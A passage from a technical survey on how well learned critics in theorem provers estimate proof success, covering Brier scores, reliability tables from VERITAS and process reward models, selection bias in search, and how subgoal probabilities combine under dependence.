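This critic is overconfident in both directions, and its Brier score is 0.22. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score is the sum of two parts. The first is the average squared gap between each estimate and the success rate of its group, here 0.1² = 0.01. The second is the average of r(1 − r), where r is the group's success rate, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The second part is small when the critic separates goals that nearly always succeed from goals that nearly always fail.

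A critic that gave all 200 goals a score of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, because half of them succeed, but it could not help a search choose among them. Its Brier score is 0 + 0.25, worse than the first critic's.

Many papers report the expected calibration error, the average absolute gap between score and success rate. It is 0.1 for the first critic and 0 for the constant one. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) points out that such measures can unfairly reward a predictor that just repeats the overall average.

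A common measure of ranking alone is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. It is 0.7 for the first critic and 0.5 for the constant one.

### What training on outcomes can achieve

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues work out what squared-error training achieves in tasks with many steps, where success is known only at the end. They study robots that pick up and move objects, but a proof search has the same structure.

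Let h be everything that has happened so far in an attempt, and p the chance that the robot's policy succeeds from there. If a predictor outputs f, its expected squared error is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on f, so the best output is f = p. The predictor with the lowest average error over all such histories is therefore the policy's value function. For a prover, this is the success probability V from Sonoda and colleagues' analysis, not V*, the highest success probability any prover could achieve.

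The p in the formula is specific to one policy, so a critic that was right for one tactic model may be wrong for a better one. The average also covers only histories that the policy produces, so training error doesn't measure how accurate the estimate is in states the policy never reaches.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use the result to apply temporal-difference learning, a training method from reinforcement learning. The usual method trains all of an attempt's estimates towards its final outcome, whereas theirs trains each estimate towards the next one and only the last towards the outcome. For a predictor given only the action probabilities of a WidowX robot arm, the change lowered the Brier score on new tasks from 0.344, worse than always predicting 0.5, to 0.192. QEDCartographer's training targets also depend on its network's later values.

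In the robot experiments, scores were usually somewhat worse on tasks outside the training set, and moving to another environment worsened them far more. A predictor trained in the LIBERO simulator got a Brier score of 0.413 on the WidowX arm, even though versions of the same policy, OpenVLA, controlled both robots. Its AUROC there was 0.54, little better than guessing.

The same problem arises when developers train a prover's critic on library theorems and use it on competition problems. Suppose the critic cannot distinguish certain library goals from certain competition goals, and the prover proves 70% of these library goals but only 30% of these competition goals. After training on the library, the critic will give both kinds a 0.7 chance of being proved.

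The critic can also cause such a change itself. Its training examples come from earlier searches, but once it guides the search, the prover visits different states. Sonoda and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to the region of states that the training data covers.

### VERITAS

*VERITAS* contains the most useful published test of a critic in a formal prover. Its critic is a prompted language model, not a trained value network, so the argument about squared error does not apply.

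In the prover's first phase, a language model writes five complete proofs of a theorem, and Lean checks them. If all five fail, the second phase starts from the parts that Lean accepted. When Lean rejects a proof at some line, the steps before that line and the goal that remains there become a new state in a search tree. In each expansion, the model writes six ways to finish the proof from a chosen state, with Lean's earlier error messages in its prompt. A theorem normally gets up to ten expansions. The prover also tries a fixed set of automated tactics to repair the failing step of each rejected proof.

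The developers ran the system on the 244 test problems of miniF2F with two inexpensive general-purpose models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Each run used a single model for every role, including the critic. The system had proved 175 theorems with Haiku and 149 with Luna by the end of the first phase, and 212 and 202 by the end of the second.

The critic scores each new state for the chance that a few more steps will complete the proof, and it rates each theorem that the first phase left open. To rate a theorem, it receives a prompt containing the statement, the failed attempts with Lean's errors, and a description of the prover as a language model that retries about ten times. It must then estimate the probability that "the prover solves it with its remaining attempts". The requested estimate is therefore this prover's chance of success within roughly this budget.

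The developers published the outcomes for these ratings. The table below leaves out the theorems that the automated tactics proved by repairing first-phase attempts. It covers 58 of the 59 theorems still open after those repairs in the Haiku run, and all 78 in the Luna run.

| Critic's estimate | Haiku: solved | Rate | Luna: solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | 2 of 23 | 9% | 1 of 29 | 3% |
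| 0.1 to 0.3 | 5 of 11 | 45% | 7 of 14 | 50% |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 9 of 11 | 82% | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| 0.6 or more | 11 of 13 | 85% | 14 of 18 | 78% |

The estimates rank the theorems well. Using only the bands, a randomly chosen solved theorem ranks above a randomly chosen unsolved one about 86% of the time in both runs. Most of this separation comes from the lower half of the scale, since theorems rated 0.3 to 0.6 were solved about as often as those rated higher.

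Estimates between 0.1 and 0.6 are too low as probabilities. Theorems rated between 0.1 and 0.3 succeeded about half the time, and those rated between 0.3 and 0.6 succeeded about 80% of the time. The success rates in the bottom and top bands fall within their ranges, but this is a weak test for the top band because it runs from 0.6 to 1. If most of the estimates in that band were above 0.9, they were too high.

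*VERITAS* gives no Brier score. If every estimate lay in the middle of its band, the score would be about 0.175 for both models, compared with 0.249 for a constant estimate equal to the overall success rate. Replacing each estimate with the success rate of its band would lower the 0.175 by only 0.04 or 0.05. By this rough calculation, the critic is informative, and miscalibration accounts for about a quarter of its remaining error.

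The critic's prompt may explain part of the underestimation. It described a prover that "retries about ten times." The actual prover got ten expansions with six candidates each, plus automatic repairs, which sounds stronger. The critic may have given a fair forecast for the prover described in its prompt.

### How far to trust the VERITAS table

The groups are small. Even if all 11 Haiku theorems in the 0.3 to 0.6 band had a true chance of 0.6, the prover would solve nine or more of them about 12% of the time. Under the same assumption, it would solve at least 14 of Luna's 17 about 5% of the time. In the band below, true chances of 0.3 would produce results at least as good as the observed ones 21% of the time for Haiku and 9% for Luna. Luck is a less likely explanation for all four results together, since each is above the top of its band. But the two runs used the same problems, so they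 are not independent evidence.

In the bottom band, a low rating itself made failure more likely. The critic predicted the result of about ten expansions, but the prover made only two for theorems rated below 0.1.

In one ablation, the developers removed the critic, so every theorem got the full budget. The prover then solved one more theorem with Haiku and five more with Luna. If all of these had been low-rated theorems, the bottom band would have had 3 successes out of 23 (13%) with Haiku and 6 out of 29 (21%) with Luna. The ratings in this band would then also have been somewhat too low, but its theorems would still have been much harder than those in the next band.

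This is only a rough correction. The ablation also removed the critic's scores for individual states, and a changed search can lose some theorems while it gains others. Results also vary between runs. Three runs of the complete system with Haiku solved 212, 214 and 213 theorems, so one extra theorem means little. Three runs with Luna solved 202, 203 and 204, so the 207 solved without the critic is more likely to reflect a real difference.

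Results from other provers are better evidence that the low-rated theorems were hard. The developers built versions of two earlier methods that also learn from Lean's feedback, and ran them with the same models without reducing the budget. One method solved two of the low-rated theorems with Haiku and none with Luna. The other solved none with Haiku and one with Luna.

The critic also had to mark whether each theorem was false as written in Lean, as some in miniF2F are. It marked 9 theorems as false in one run and 12 in the other, and the prover then proved one of them. Because that label concerned the theorem's truth rather than the prover's ability, the proof showed it was wrong.

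None of these results cover the critic's first task. The scores in *VERITAS* are closer to a trained critic's value estimates, but *VERITAS* does not report how often states with a given score led to a proof.

### Process reward models

Researchers have studied calibration more closely in informal mathematics, where language models write solutions in ordinary language and a program checks only the final answer. A process reward model is a network that scores partial solutions, and developers often read the score as the chance that the finished solution will be correct.

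To test this reading, Park and colleagues had a language model finish each of a set of its own partial solutions many times. The share of correct endings estimates the true probability of success from that partial solution.

Park and colleagues used problems from MATH-500, a standard benchmark, and from AIME, a harder American competition. The same reward model scored solutions by six language models. The table shows the reward model's expected calibration error for three of them, before and after they retrained its output layer on measured success rates.

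| Model writing the solutions | MATH-500, before | After | AIME, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Most of the original error was overestimation. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, the full Brier score was 0.414, and a version that counts only estimates above the measured success rate was 0.402. A predictor that always answered 0 would score about as well as the 0.004 in the table, because Llama-3.2-1B solves only about 0.4% of AIME problems in one attempt.

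Two papers treat overestimation as a general problem. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) also report it in *Distributional Process Reward Models* and propose a correction that improves on Park and colleagues' method when the reward model already ranks solutions reliably. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) also measures overestimation with the one-sided Brier score.

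Park and colleagues' explanation is that the success probability depends on which model finishes the solution, and the reward model's input doesn't include that information. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B solves 23% of the problems in one attempt and Qwen-2.5-7B solves 80%. Before either has written anything, the reward model's only input is the problem, so it gives both the same score, which cannot be right for both.

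A critic trained on a single prover's results does not start with this disadvantage, so the overestimation may not carry over to formal provers. Its labels may even cause underestimation, because they count provable goals as failures when a search stops too early. This is an error only if the score is meant to estimate provability. The disadvantage returns if developers keep an old critic after they replace the tactic model.

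Overestimation has a practical cost when a program uses the scores to set its budget. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for at least one success with probability C is

ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

For C = 0.99, this gives 2 attempts if p is 0.9 and 13 if p is 0.3. When Park and colleagues applied a rule of this kind to the uncorrected scores, Llama-3.2-1B got about one of a possible 64 attempts per MATH-500 problem and solved 23% of the problems. With the corrected scores, it used 64% of the possible attempts and solved 46%, compared with 48% when it used all 64 attempts per problem.

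### Open conjectures

Prompted models can also be far too confident. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, each of which it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. The model recorded its estimate for each conjecture, then worked on them for about three weeks. The main analysis covers 87 conjectures, because some turned out to be already solved or badly formulated.

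The average estimate was 0.617, and the model resolved 9 of the 87, or about 10%. The Brier score was 0.351. Success was rarer than predicted at every level:

| Estimate | Conjectures | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.59 | 42 | 2 |
| 0.60 to 0.69 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.70 to 0.79 | 17 | 3 |
| 0.80 to 0.89 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.90 or more | 1 | 0 |

The ratings still ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated 0.75 or higher, and 5 of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues report that the model often mistook a plausible reduction for a full proof. For example, it reduced the conjecture it had rated 0.9 to a set of inequalities that it then could not prove.

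One prompted critic's estimates were too low in the middle of the scale, and another model's were much too high throughout. The tasks differ in several ways that could matter. VERITAS's critic rates competition problems, most of which have known solutions, and it sees several failed attempts first. The other model rated open conjectures before making a serious attempt at them. The budget for the conjectures was also not fixed, so it is less clear what event the estimates were about. Neither study varied these conditions, so the results do not show which of them matter. They do show that a prompted model's calibration on one kind of problem is a poor guide to its calibration on another.

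### Trained critics in formal provers

Nobody seems to have published a reliability table or a Brier score for a trained value network in a formal prover. Developers usually report how many theorems the prover proves, as Kripner and Straka do for NanoProof and Lample and colleagues do for their prover. *LeanProgress* (2025) does test its predictor's accuracy directly, but the predictor estimates the number of steps left in a Lean proof rather than the chance of success. LEVER's developers also compared predictions with actual values, but the predictions were of costs.

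Gauthier comes closest to measuring calibration, reporting that TacticToe's network classified 84.7% of unseen goals correctly. That accuracy does not show whether the network's scores are calibrated, because a network that answered only 0.49 and 0.51 could be as accurate as one that answered only 0 and 1. The second network would have a Brier score of 0.153, slightly worse than the 0.148 it would get by predicting about 18%, the overall rate of positive labels, for every goal.

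The network may be overconfident about unseen goals. It classified 97.5% of its training goals correctly, nearly 13 percentage points more than for unseen ones. A network that fits its training labels this closely has probably learned to give scores near 0 or 1. If it also gives such scores to unseen goals, they are too extreme for its accuracy there. This is a guess, because Gauthier's figures do not include the scores.

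Calibration matters in practice for TacticToe because Gauthier added a command that shows users the network's estimate for the current goal. Gauthier suggests that a high value might encourage a user to hand the goal to the prover. A user who sees 0.9 will probably expect the prover to succeed most of the time.

The missing measurement would not be hard to make. A researcher could freeze a prover and its critic, collect goals from the prover's searches, and group them by the critic's score. They could then run a fresh search from each goal with a fixed budget and count the successes in each group. Fresh searches are needed because the original ones gave more effort to high-scoring goals, much as VERITAS gave less to low-scoring theorems. It would also be best to take only one goal from each theorem, since goals that depend on the same missing lemma tend to succeed or fail together.

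About 385 goals per band are enough to estimate a success rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Five bands would need about 1,900 searches, which would take at most 16 hours on a single machine at TacticToe's limit of 30 seconds each. Kripner and Straka have released NanoProof's code, training data and weights, so outsiders could run a similar test. NanoProof's critic predicts the length of a proof, so they would have to compare predicted with actual lengths and separately count the goals the prover fails to prove.

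### Picking the highest estimate

Even a critic whose errors average out to zero will, on average, overestimate the chance of success from the states a search selects. Suppose ten states each have a true success probability of 0.3, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each estimate has only a 16% chance of being above 0.4, but there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten is. If the search picks the state with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about 0.45, but the search will succeed only 30% of the time.

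This selection bias arises because the highest score tends to belong to a state whose error happened to be large and positive. The bias grows with the number of states. With 100 such states, each with a true chance of 0.3, the highest estimate averages about 0.55, and with 1,000 it averages about 0.62.

An estimator can have a good reliability table over all goals and still overrate the states that a search selects. Most goals rated 0.45 may really have a chance near 0.45, but within one search, ten candidates may all come from the same difficult theorem and have similar chances. The differences between their scores are then mostly error, so choosing the highest score mostly selects for error. Detecting this would require a separate reliability table for the states that the search selected.

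*Improve Agents without Retraining* (2021) analyses the same effect in tree search with a learned value function. If there are A possible actions at each step and the search looks d steps ahead, the bias grows roughly with the square root of d × log A. The bias is larger on branches that follow actions the trained policy would not have chosen, because the value function was trained on fewer examples of them and is less accurate there. The search therefore tends to favour the states where the value function is least reliable. The paper corrects for this by subtracting an estimate of the extra bias from the values of those branches.

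Selection may also have contributed to the overconfidence about open conjectures, because ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 0.5 or higher. Errors of the size in the example are far too small to explain the result, since an estimate of 0.62 for a true chance of 0.10 would require an error of five standard deviations. The model's estimates must have been much noisier than that, or too high even before selection. The study's data can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because they don't include estimates for the problems the model passed over.

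## Combining estimates across subgoals

Even a perfectly calibrated critic gives only the chance of proving each goal separately. The search has to combine these chances to estimate how likely the prover is to prove every subgoal a tactic leaves, since the tactic fails otherwise, and how likely at least one of several tactics is to work, since one is enough to prove the goal.

### What the laws of probability allow

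Suppose a tactic leaves subgoals A and B, and the prover has a 0.7 chance of proving each. In 100 such cases, A fails in 30 and B fails in 30. If they fail in the same 30 cases, the prover proves both in 70. If they never fail together, 60 cases contain a failure and the prover proves both in only 40. The chance of proving both can therefore be anything from 0.4 to 0.7. For any chances a and b,

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b).

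Now let A and B be two alternative tactics that each work with a chance of 0.7. The chance that at least one works is between 0.7 and 1, and in general

max(a, b) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b).

Assuming independence gives a single value within each range: 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for both subgoals and 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91 for at least one tactic. Since P(A or B) = a + b − P(A and B), an error in P(A and B) implies an equal and opposite error in P(A or B). If two events tend to happen together, assuming independence underestimates the probability of both and overestimates the probability of at least one.

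The range of possible joint probabilities widens with the number of subgoals. Ten subgoals at 0.9 each have a joint probability between 0 and 0.9, and it is about 0.35 if the subgoals are independent. The exact rule is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), but a critic that takes only B as input cannot estimate P(B given A).

### HyperTree Proof Search

Lample and colleagues built their 2022 prover around an algorithm called HyperTree Proof Search, which repeats three steps. First, it selects an outline of a whole proof by picking one tactic for the theorem, then one for each resulting subgoal, and so on until it reaches goals it has not yet worked on. Proving all of these goals, the leaves of the outline, would prove the theorem. Second, the tactic model proposes tactics for every leaf, and the proof assistant runs them.

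In the third step, the search gives each leaf a value of 1 if it is solved, 0 if every proposed tactic has failed, and the critic's estimate otherwise. It then multiplies these values back up the outline. Lample and colleagues "assume that the solvability of subgoals is independent, for simplicity".

For every goal and tactic, the search records the number of visits N and the sum W of the values from those visits. The tactic's estimated value is the average, Q = W/N. In the induction example, the first visit to `induction k` might give 0.54. A second visit, after the base case is closed, might give 0.60. A third, which follows a poor tactic further down, might give 0.30. Then W is 1.44 and Q is 0.48.

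The search also uses this averaging for alternative tactics. Each outline contains only one tactic per goal, so the search never calculates the chance that at least one of several tactics works. Suppose the base case is closed, and the search tries two tactics on the induction step, once each, with values of 0.9 and 0.1. These two visits contribute an average of 0.5 to the value of `induction k`. But the chance that at least one tactic works must be at least 0.9, the chance for the better tactic alone. The average rises as the search returns to the better tactic, reaching 0.82 after nine visits to it and one to the other. Once the search has a complete proof through a tactic, it ignores the average and treats the tactic as solved.

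As in GPT-f, the critic's score is the probability that the tactic model assigns to one of two answers, here "provable" rather than "unprovable". The model starts with no training for this task and learns it from the prover's own searches. Its training target is 1 for goals that a search proved and 0 for goals where every tactic failed. For a goal that is still open after many visits, the target is the Q of the tactic that the search ranks highest, such as 0.48.

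GPT-f's developers would have labeled such an open goal as a failure. When Lample and colleagues tried that, their prover solved 63.1% of the mathematical identities, against 78.1% with graded targets and 65.6% with no critic. On held-out Metamath theorems, it solved 57.4% with either kind of target. Wrong negative labels can thus make a critic worse than having none, though they did not do so everywhere.

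For open goals, the graded targets come from the search's calculation rather than an outcome, so training no longer pushes the critic's output towards an observed frequency. The critic also learns from targets that assume subgoals are independent. If two open subgoals each have a 0.7 chance of being proved and always succeed or fail together, their parent also has a 0.7 chance, but its target is near 0.49. The critic learns to reproduce the 0.49, and later searches may multiply it by other estimates.

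### The origin of the product rule

The product rule is far older than neural provers. Saffidine and Cazenave, in *Developments on Product Propagation*, cite a 1968 paper by James Slagle and Philip Bursky on MULTIPLE, a program that used the rule both to prove theorems and to play the board game kalah. That paper is probably not the first source. Slagle and Halpern (1982), in *An Intelligent Control Strategy for Computer Consultation*, give the product for "and" and its counterpart for "or", both assuming independence. They credit the search method based on these formulas to three papers, the earliest of which Slagle published in 1965. MULTIPLE also predates Judea Pearl's work of the 1980s, to which Chi and Nau credit the rule in *Comparing Minimax and Product in a Variety of Games*.

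MULTIPLE used the product to decide where to work next. It chose the goal whose probability had the largest effect on the theorem's probability per unit of effort. For example, if two subgoals have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the product is 0.54. Raising the harder subgoal's probability by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the product, while raising the easier one's by 0.1 adds only 0.06. If both subgoals take equal effort, the program works on the harder one first.

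### Taking the hardest subgoal

A search could instead give a tactic the value of its hardest subgoal. AlphaProof does something similar with proof lengths, counting only the longest remaining branch. The lowest subgoal probability is the highest possible probability that all the subgoals are provable, so it can overestimate that probability but not underestimate it.

| Joint value | Two subgoals at 0.7 | Ten subgoals at 0.7 | Correct if |
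|---|---|---|---|
| minimum | 0.7 | 0.7 | success on the hardest subgoal guarantees success on the others |
| product | 0.49 | 0.03 | the subgoals are independent |
| lowest possible | 0.4 | 0 | failures coincide as rarely as possible |

The minimum of the subgoals' estimates does not account for how many subgoals a tactic leaves. It also does not change when the prover makes progress on the easier ones. For example, if two subgoals have estimates of 0.9 and 0.6, the minimum is still 0.6 after the prover closes the first. Slagle and Halpern preferred the product partly because it uses every subgoal's estimate.

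The minimum does have one advantage over the product, because it requires only the order of the scores to be right. Suppose one tactic leaves two subgoals at 0.7, and another leaves a single subgoal at 0.45. Under the product, the first tactic ranks higher, by 0.49 to 0.45. If the critic's scores were all half as large, the second would rank higher, by 0.225 to 0.1225. Under the minimum, the first ranks higher in both cases. Miscalibration that would be harmless in a best-first search can therefore lead a search that multiplies scores to choose the wrong tactic.

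Experiments with games give this mixed support. In a small version of kalah, Chi and Nau played the product against minimax, which takes the minimum on the opponent's turns and the maximum on the player's own. The product won 63.4% of games with their least reliable evaluation function and 51.2% with the most reliable. They considered a function more reliable if it less often ranked a lost position above a won one, so minimax gained on the product when positions were ordered better. But *An Evaluation of Two Alternatives to Minimax* (Nau, Purdom and Tzeng, 1985) found that the product gained in an artificial game when the estimated chances of winning became more accurate. The results may differ because an evaluation can improve either by ordering positions better or by giving more accurate probabilities, and the product benefits more from the second.

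*The Mathematical Game* (Pierre, Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2023) offers the most direct comparison for theorem proving. It tests several search methods on the same 200 theorems in Holophrasm, a neural prover for Metamath. In one minute, a search that multiplied values proved 138 theorems, and one that averaged them, with an exploration formula from AlphaZero, proved 136. A search modeled on HyperTree Proof Search did worse because expanding every subgoal of a tactic took too long in Holophrasm. A search that combined products with an exploration formula did best, proving 144 theorems in four minutes. But Pierre and colleagues tuned that formula on the same 200 theorems, and the differences are small, so the results give little reason to prefer one way of combining values over another. Their minimax search proved up to 117 theorems, but it looked only for complete proofs of limited depth and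 did not take the minimum of estimated probabilities.

### Adding costs

Costs are easier to combine than probabilities because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values, even when the quantities are closely related. If a critic such as LEVER's estimates an expected cost of 10 cents for one subgoal and 20 cents for another, the expected total is 30 cents.

If the expected costs of attempting two subgoals are 10 and 20 cents, the expected total is 30 cents only if the prover pays for both in full. If it has a 0.7 chance of proving the first and drops the second whenever the first fails, the expected total is 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 24 cents. The sum is also too high if one lemma serves both subgoals, because the prover pays for that lemma only once. A total of 30 cents doesn't indicate how likely the prover is to succeed.

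Proof-number search, an older method from game playing, also adds. It estimates the smallest number of open goals the prover still has to close by summing over a tactic's subgoals and taking the minimum over alternative tactics. It did worse than the product in Pierre and colleagues' comparison. But proof-number search did not use Holophrasm's estimates of provability, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding instead of multiplying.

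Multiplying the subgoals' probabilities is equivalent to adding their negative logarithms. A subgoal at 0.7 contributes 0.36 (using natural logarithms), and two such subgoals contribute 0.71. Unlike a sum of expected values, this sum is correct only if the subgoals are independent, because it represents a joint probability.

### How subgoals become dependent

**A shared lemma.** Suppose that subgoals A and B both need a lemma, which the prover finds 80% of the time. With the lemma, it proves each subgoal with a chance of 0.875, independently of the other. Without it, it proves neither. Each subgoal then has a 0.7 chance, but the chance of proving both is

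0.8 × 0.875² = 0.61,

and not 0.49. If A and B belonged to two alternative tactics, the chance that at least one worked would be 0.79 and not 0.91.

The gap grows with the number of subgoals. Five subgoals that depend on the lemma in this way have a joint chance of 0.41, but the product of their individual estimates is 0.17. A search that multiplies estimates would therefore rank a tactic with one subgoal at 0.3 above the tactic with five, although the tactic with five is more likely to succeed.

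Subgoals can also be correlated for reasons other than a shared lemma. A critic's estimates may reflect uncertainty about how good the prover is at the kind of mathematics a theorem involves, and that uncertainty affects every subgoal. For alternative tactics, the common cause can be the truth of the goal itself. Suppose that six tactics each leave one subgoal, estimated at 0.3. If the subgoals were independent, the chance that at least one tactic works would be 0.88. But if the original goal is false, all six must fail, because in Lean a proof of the subgoal that a tactic leaves would also prove the original goal. If the 0.3 reflects only doubt about whether the goal is true, the chance that at least one tactic works is still 0.3.

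Assuming that subgoals are independent can also make the combined estimate too low. To prove that a distant digit of pi is even or odd, a prover could try to prove either that it is even or that it is odd. Each of these goals has a 0.5 probability of being true, so assuming independence gives a 0.75 probability that at least one is true. The correct probability is 1, because exactly one of them must be true.

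If the same goal, rated 0.7, occurs in two branches of a proof, the prover has to prove it only once. The chance of proving both occurrences is therefore 0.7, but multiplying the values from the two branches gives 0.49. Lample and colleagues store identical goals together, which avoids proving them twice. The product rule as they define it would still count the goal's value in each branch.

Slagle and Halpern noticed a related problem when a goal has two parents. They add the goal's effects on the theorem along both paths, but this does not remove the double counting from the probability. If the repeated goal has probability x, the product is x², so a small change in x appears to change the theorem's probability by 2x times as much, or 1.4 times when x is 0.7. The theorem's true probability is x, so the two changes should be equal. Slagle and Halpern also found no perfect way to carry such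 effects up the tree. They suggested that ignoring the problem might be most practical, since the program could lose more time on corrections than it saved.

Some tactics leave a value for the prover to fill in later, which Lean calls a metavariable, and several subgoals can share it. For example, a tactic can split the false claim that some whole number n is greater than 3 and less than 2 into the subgoals n > 3 and n < 2, leaving n open. The prover can easily solve the first with n = 4 and the second with n = 1, so each has a chance near 1 of being proved on its own. The chance of proving both together is 0 because they have to use the same n.

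This result lies outside the range that the laws of probability seemed to allow because the prover has estimated the wrong events. "Some n satisfies the first condition" and "some n satisfies the second" can both be true even when no single n satisfies both. To avoid this error, Lample and colleagues' system checks subgoals for shared metavariables and separates them only when they share none.

**A common budget.** Estimates for separate subgoals can also assume more total computing time than the prover has. Suppose a proof of A takes 40 verifier calls with probability 0.4, 80 calls with probability 0.3, and more than 100 otherwise, and the same is true of B, independently. With 100 calls for each subgoal, the prover proves each with probability 0.7. With 100 calls for both, it succeeds only if each proof takes 40, which has probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. This is below both the product of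 the separate estimates, 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the minimum they seem to imply, 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, because each estimate assumed the full budget.

If A and B are alternatives, spending all 100 calls on one gives a 0.7 chance of success. Splitting the calls equally gives each a 0.4 chance, for a combined chance of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Trying both tactics is therefore worse than committing to one, even though combining the two 0.7 estimates as if they were independent gives 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

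A shared budget matters only for estimates of what this prover will achieve, which is what most critics' labels record. It does not affect whether the subgoals are true or have proofs.

A search may still work well when its probabilities are wrong. Saffidine and Cazenave acknowledge that the independence assumption usually fails, and that a game position is either won or lost, not a random event. They use the product because it is simple and effective. On 77,012 opening positions of the board game Y, their product search solved all but two within a minute each, while a search based on random play left 578 unsolved. They also report another researcher's disappointing results in shogi.

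### Treating all open goals as one state

A prover can avoid the assumption by never splitting the list of open goals. The critic then rates the whole list, and it can learn that a certain pair of subgoals succeeds together 61% of the time. According to Lample and colleagues, Polu and Sutskever handle shared metavariables this way, by giving their model the entire proof state. Sonoda and colleagues also define their success probability for the whole state and the remaining budget, so it covers all four kinds of dependence.

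The first disadvantage of keeping subgoals together is a larger search. If each of two subgoals can lead to ten states, a prover that separates them has 20 states to consider, while one that keeps them together may have 100 pairs. For five subgoals, the numbers are 50 and 100,000. A prover that separates subgoals can also work on them in parallel and reuse a proof of one with every attempt at another. Lample and colleagues split subgoals wherever possible for these reasons.

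Learning also becomes harder, because any particular combination of goals is rarer in the training data than each goal alone, and the label "failed" does not indicate which goal caused the failure. A critic trained without any similar combination may do no better than the product of the individual estimates.

A compromise would be to show the critic both subgoals and have it estimate the chance of proving B once A has been proved. Multiplying this by the chance of proving A gives the exact chance of proving both, however the subgoals depend on each other. In the lemma example, a proof of A shows that the prover has found the lemma, so the chance of proving B rises to 0.875, and 0.7 × 0.875 gives the correct 0.61. The prover could still search for the two proofs separately if the subgoals share no metavariables and the estimates account for the shared budget.

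### Revising the assumption

The heuristic estimators that Christiano, Neyman and Xu propose also start by assuming independence, but revise their estimates when an argument shows a connection, as in the estimate of how often N and N + 2 are both prime. Similarly, an argument that A and B need the same lemma would raise a prover's joint estimate for A and B from 0.49 to 0.61.

HyperTree Proof Search has no comparable step. Its values change when a search closes a goal, runs out of tactics or calls the critic again, but the next backup still multiplies them. The check for shared metavariables comes closest, since it detects one specific connection between subgoals and keeps those subgoals together. A prover could check for repeated subgoals similarly, by comparing the goals in an outline and counting each only once. Shared lemmas are harder to detect, because it often becomes clear that two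 subgoals need the same lemma only after the prover has proved one of them.

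## Consistency across logically related statements

A critic's estimates can contradict each other even if the search never combines them. The critic may give high values to both a statement and its negation, or very different values to two versions of the same statement. A researcher can find such contradictions without knowing which statements have proofs, so looking for them is one of the few ways to check estimates for statements that nobody has settled.

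### Which laws apply to which event

The consistency laws for an estimate depend on whether it is the probability that a statement is true, that a proof of it exists, or that a particular prover will find a proof within its budget. The table assumes that φ and ψ are complete statements and that the axioms are consistent and prove the relation between them.

| Relation | Credence in truth | Estimate that a proof exists | Success probability |
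|---|---|---|---|
| φ and its negation | sum to exactly 1 | sum to at most 1 | sum to at most 1 |
| φ implies ψ | ψ at least as high as φ | ψ at least as high as φ | either may be higher |
| φ and ψ are equivalent | equal | equal | may differ |
| ψ is φ with its variables renamed | equal | equal | may differ if the prover reads the names |

**Negation.** Provability estimates for a statement and its negation can add up to less than 1 because some statements, such as the continuum hypothesis, have neither a proof nor a disproof. The sum can exceed 1 by at most the probability that the axioms are inconsistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything. Someone who puts that probability at 1% could defend a sum of 1.01, but not 1.2. Success probabilities have the same upper limit, and their sum is often far below it because the prover may fail on both.

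These laws hold for complete statements but can fail for the proof states inside a search. If k is an arbitrary natural number, neither k = 0 nor k ≠ 0 has a proof. If the assumptions include both n < m and m < n, every goal and its negation have proofs, so 1 is the correct value for both. States with contradictory assumptions are common because proof by contradiction works by reaching one. To test negation, a researcher therefore has to negate the whole theorem, including its assumptions and its "for every" quantifiers.

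A stronger statement can be easier to prove than a weaker one. For example, the sum of the first n odd numbers is n², which implies that the sum is a perfect square. Induction proves the stronger claim easily, since n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². For the weaker claim, the induction hypothesis gives only that the sum so far is some square s², and s² + 2n + 1 need not be a square. A prover that tries plain induction might succeed on the stronger claim 90% of the time and on the weaker one 30% of the time, and a critic would be right to predict those rates.

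The implication from φ to ψ constrains what the best possible prover could do. If three more tactics derive ψ from φ, then any 20-tactic proof of φ extends to a 23-tactic proof of ψ.

If two statements are equivalent, the axioms prove both or neither, so only a prover's chance of success can differ between them. In practice it differs a lot. Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, rewrote each of the 488 problems in miniF2F in 5 to 15 ways, with a Lean certificate that each version is equivalent to the original. They gave the roughly 5,700 statements to language models that write whole proofs.

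With eight attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 78.4% of the original validation problems but 71.1% when it got a randomly chosen rewrite of each. On the test problems the drop was smaller, from 61.7% to 59.7%. Olejniczak and colleagues take the larger drop as a sign that the model depends on surface features of the validation problems, which its developers used for model selection. But in a few cases the model failed all 64 attempts at the original and succeeded in all 16 attempts at an equivalent rewrite.

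An accurate success estimate would be near 0 for one of those statements and near 1 for the other, while an accurate provability estimate would be 1 for both.

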